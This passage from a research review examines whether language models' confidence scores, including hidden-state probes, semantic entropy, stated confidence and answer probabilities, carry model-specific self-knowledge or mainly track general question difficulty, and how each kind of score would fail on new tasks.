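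The disagreement test puts outside probes at a disadvantage. Because the models usually agree, a probe trained on all questions learns to treat signs of the outsider's own success as signs of the target's. On questions where the models disagree, those signs always point the wrong way. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.56 for its own probe and 0.48 for the best outside probe, which is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the gap therefore comes from the test misleading the outside probe, and 0.04 overstates how much a self-probe would add in normal use. But if the outsider's hidden states mislead the probe in this way, they must contain something specific to the outsider, which still supports the claim that hidden states carry information about a particular model.

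The advantage is also small in absolute terms. On factual disagreements, the self-probes' AUROCs at their best layers were only about 0.53 to 0.61, so a user would learn very little from the probes about which of these questions a model would get right.

On factual questions, the self-advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, and grew from there. This would make sense if the model were starting to retrieve the fact at that point. Ashuach and colleagues also ran only the names and nouns from each question through the model. Probes on the resulting hidden states kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. Much of the signal therefore reflects how the model responds to the topic. That response could reflect general difficulty, since obscure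 people are unfamiliar to most models, or this model's own familiarity with the topic. On GSM1K, the probes' AUROC fell to chance, because the names and nouns contain little information about the calculation.

A model could have a real self-advantage without monitoring itself. Research on whether models can predict their own behavior offers two simpler explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that a model may work out its reply internally and then base its prediction on that. A confidence score produced this way would still be useful, since an early attempt at recalling a fact is good evidence of whether the model can recall it. The other explanation, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Song and colleagues, is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. If that explains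 the advantage on facts, a closely related model should do almost as well. Comparing probes from two versions of the same model with probes from unrelated models would help settle this.

### Confidence before and during the answer

Scores that need no training can also reflect general difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. The semantic entropy of one model's answers had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with this share on both sets of problems. Among the problems the model had solved, the correlation was still 0.40 on one set and 0.48 on the other. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that semantic entropy tracks difficulty beyond the model's own correctness. But the model may have solved some of those problems reliably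 and others by luck, so part of the correlation could reflect its own chance of success.

A model's stated confidence seems to contain almost nothing specific to that model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When one model answered yes and another no, the one that answered yes was slightly more likely to get the question right, but this difference disappeared once they controlled for differences in overall accuracy. One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

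This is consistent with the probe results, because earlier experiments on how models compute stated confidence showed that the hidden states contain useful information missing from the stated number.

More model-specific information becomes available once the model starts answering. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) studied models that take images as well as text, on 11 kinds of task such as counting objects and reading charts. They removed the part of each model's accuracy that the other models' average accuracy could explain, did the same for its confidence, and correlated what was left. A confidence score that tracks only the difficulty shared across models would get a correlation of 0.

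When 26 open-weight models predicted their accuracy in advance, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.12 with their actual accuracy, which could be chance. The probabilities they gave to their own answers, averaged over five questions of each kind, had a correlation of 0.26. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of −0.01, so this signal was specific to the model. Averaged over all the questions of each kind, answer probabilities had correlations of 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, while the two models' advance predictions had correlations of −0.03 and −0.45.

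This may be one reason why sequence probability held up better than probes on unseen short-answer tasks. Sequence probability comes from the model's own attempt at the new question, and no part of it was fitted to an earlier task. The same point may also explain why Ashuach and colleagues found no self-advantage in mathematics. Their probes read the hidden state before the model had begun its working, and so before it could have made a mistake in it.

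### How each kind of score would fail on a new task

Trained scores seem to get most of their ability to rank answers from how hard a question is for models in general, and a little from the model's own knowledge on factual questions. The balance matters for transfer to unseen tasks because these two kinds of information should fail in different ways.

Suppose a score estimates only general difficulty, and training on trivia has adjusted it to the model's ability at trivia. The new task is programming, at which this model is unusually good. If the model is better than expected by the same amount on every problem, the score will be too low by a constant in log-odds. It will still rank the problems correctly, and a few dozen labeled answers will be enough to correct for the constant. But if the model is unusually good at Python and unusually bad at other languages, the score will also rank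 the problems wrongly, and adding a constant can't correct the ranking.

A true self-estimate would adjust to the model's strengths in both cases without any new labels, but only if the internal signal means the same thing on both tasks. If it doesn't, the score will no longer reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones, even if programming is no harder for this model than for any other.

After training on MMLU, the generalized model ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a model trained on TriviaQA did (AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained model. This is the failure one would expect from a shared-difficulty estimate. Recalibrating the generalized model with 5% of the TriviaQA examples reduced its ECE to 0.031. The generalized model was given the answers, so some of what transferred was its ability to check them.

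Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their accuracy on some kinds of visual task, then tested them on other kinds. They trained each model once on its own accuracy record and once on another model's. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on the test tasks by 13 to 16 percentage points. After training on their own records, their average error was at most 2.3 points. After training on another model's record, their predictions were off by 7.5 to 9.1 points, in the direction of that model's accuracy.

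Kim and Moon conclude that the models learned their own level of accuracy, which is a modest achievement. Every kind of task was used for testing in one round and for training in the others, so a model that always stated its average accuracy on the training tasks would also have been about right on average.

The models did not learn which tasks were hard for them, including those that were also hard for other models. When asked which of two unseen kinds of task they would do better on, models trained on their own records chose correctly between 48% and 68% of the time, and those trained on another model's record between 52% and 63%. Choosing the kind of task on which other models had the higher average accuracy was correct at least 94% of the time.

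Some evidence of transfer fits both explanations. The value heads gave higher scores when a relevant Wikipedia article came before the question, but an article makes a question easier for any model that can read it. A comparison with an outsider on the new task would separate the explanations. The text-only predictor from the probe experiments was such an outsider, and it did much worse than the model's own probe on most unseen factual questions. But it used an embedding model, which may extract less from a question than a full language model does. A language model of similar ability would be a fairer outsider, but Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. made that comparison only with training and test questions from the same dataset.
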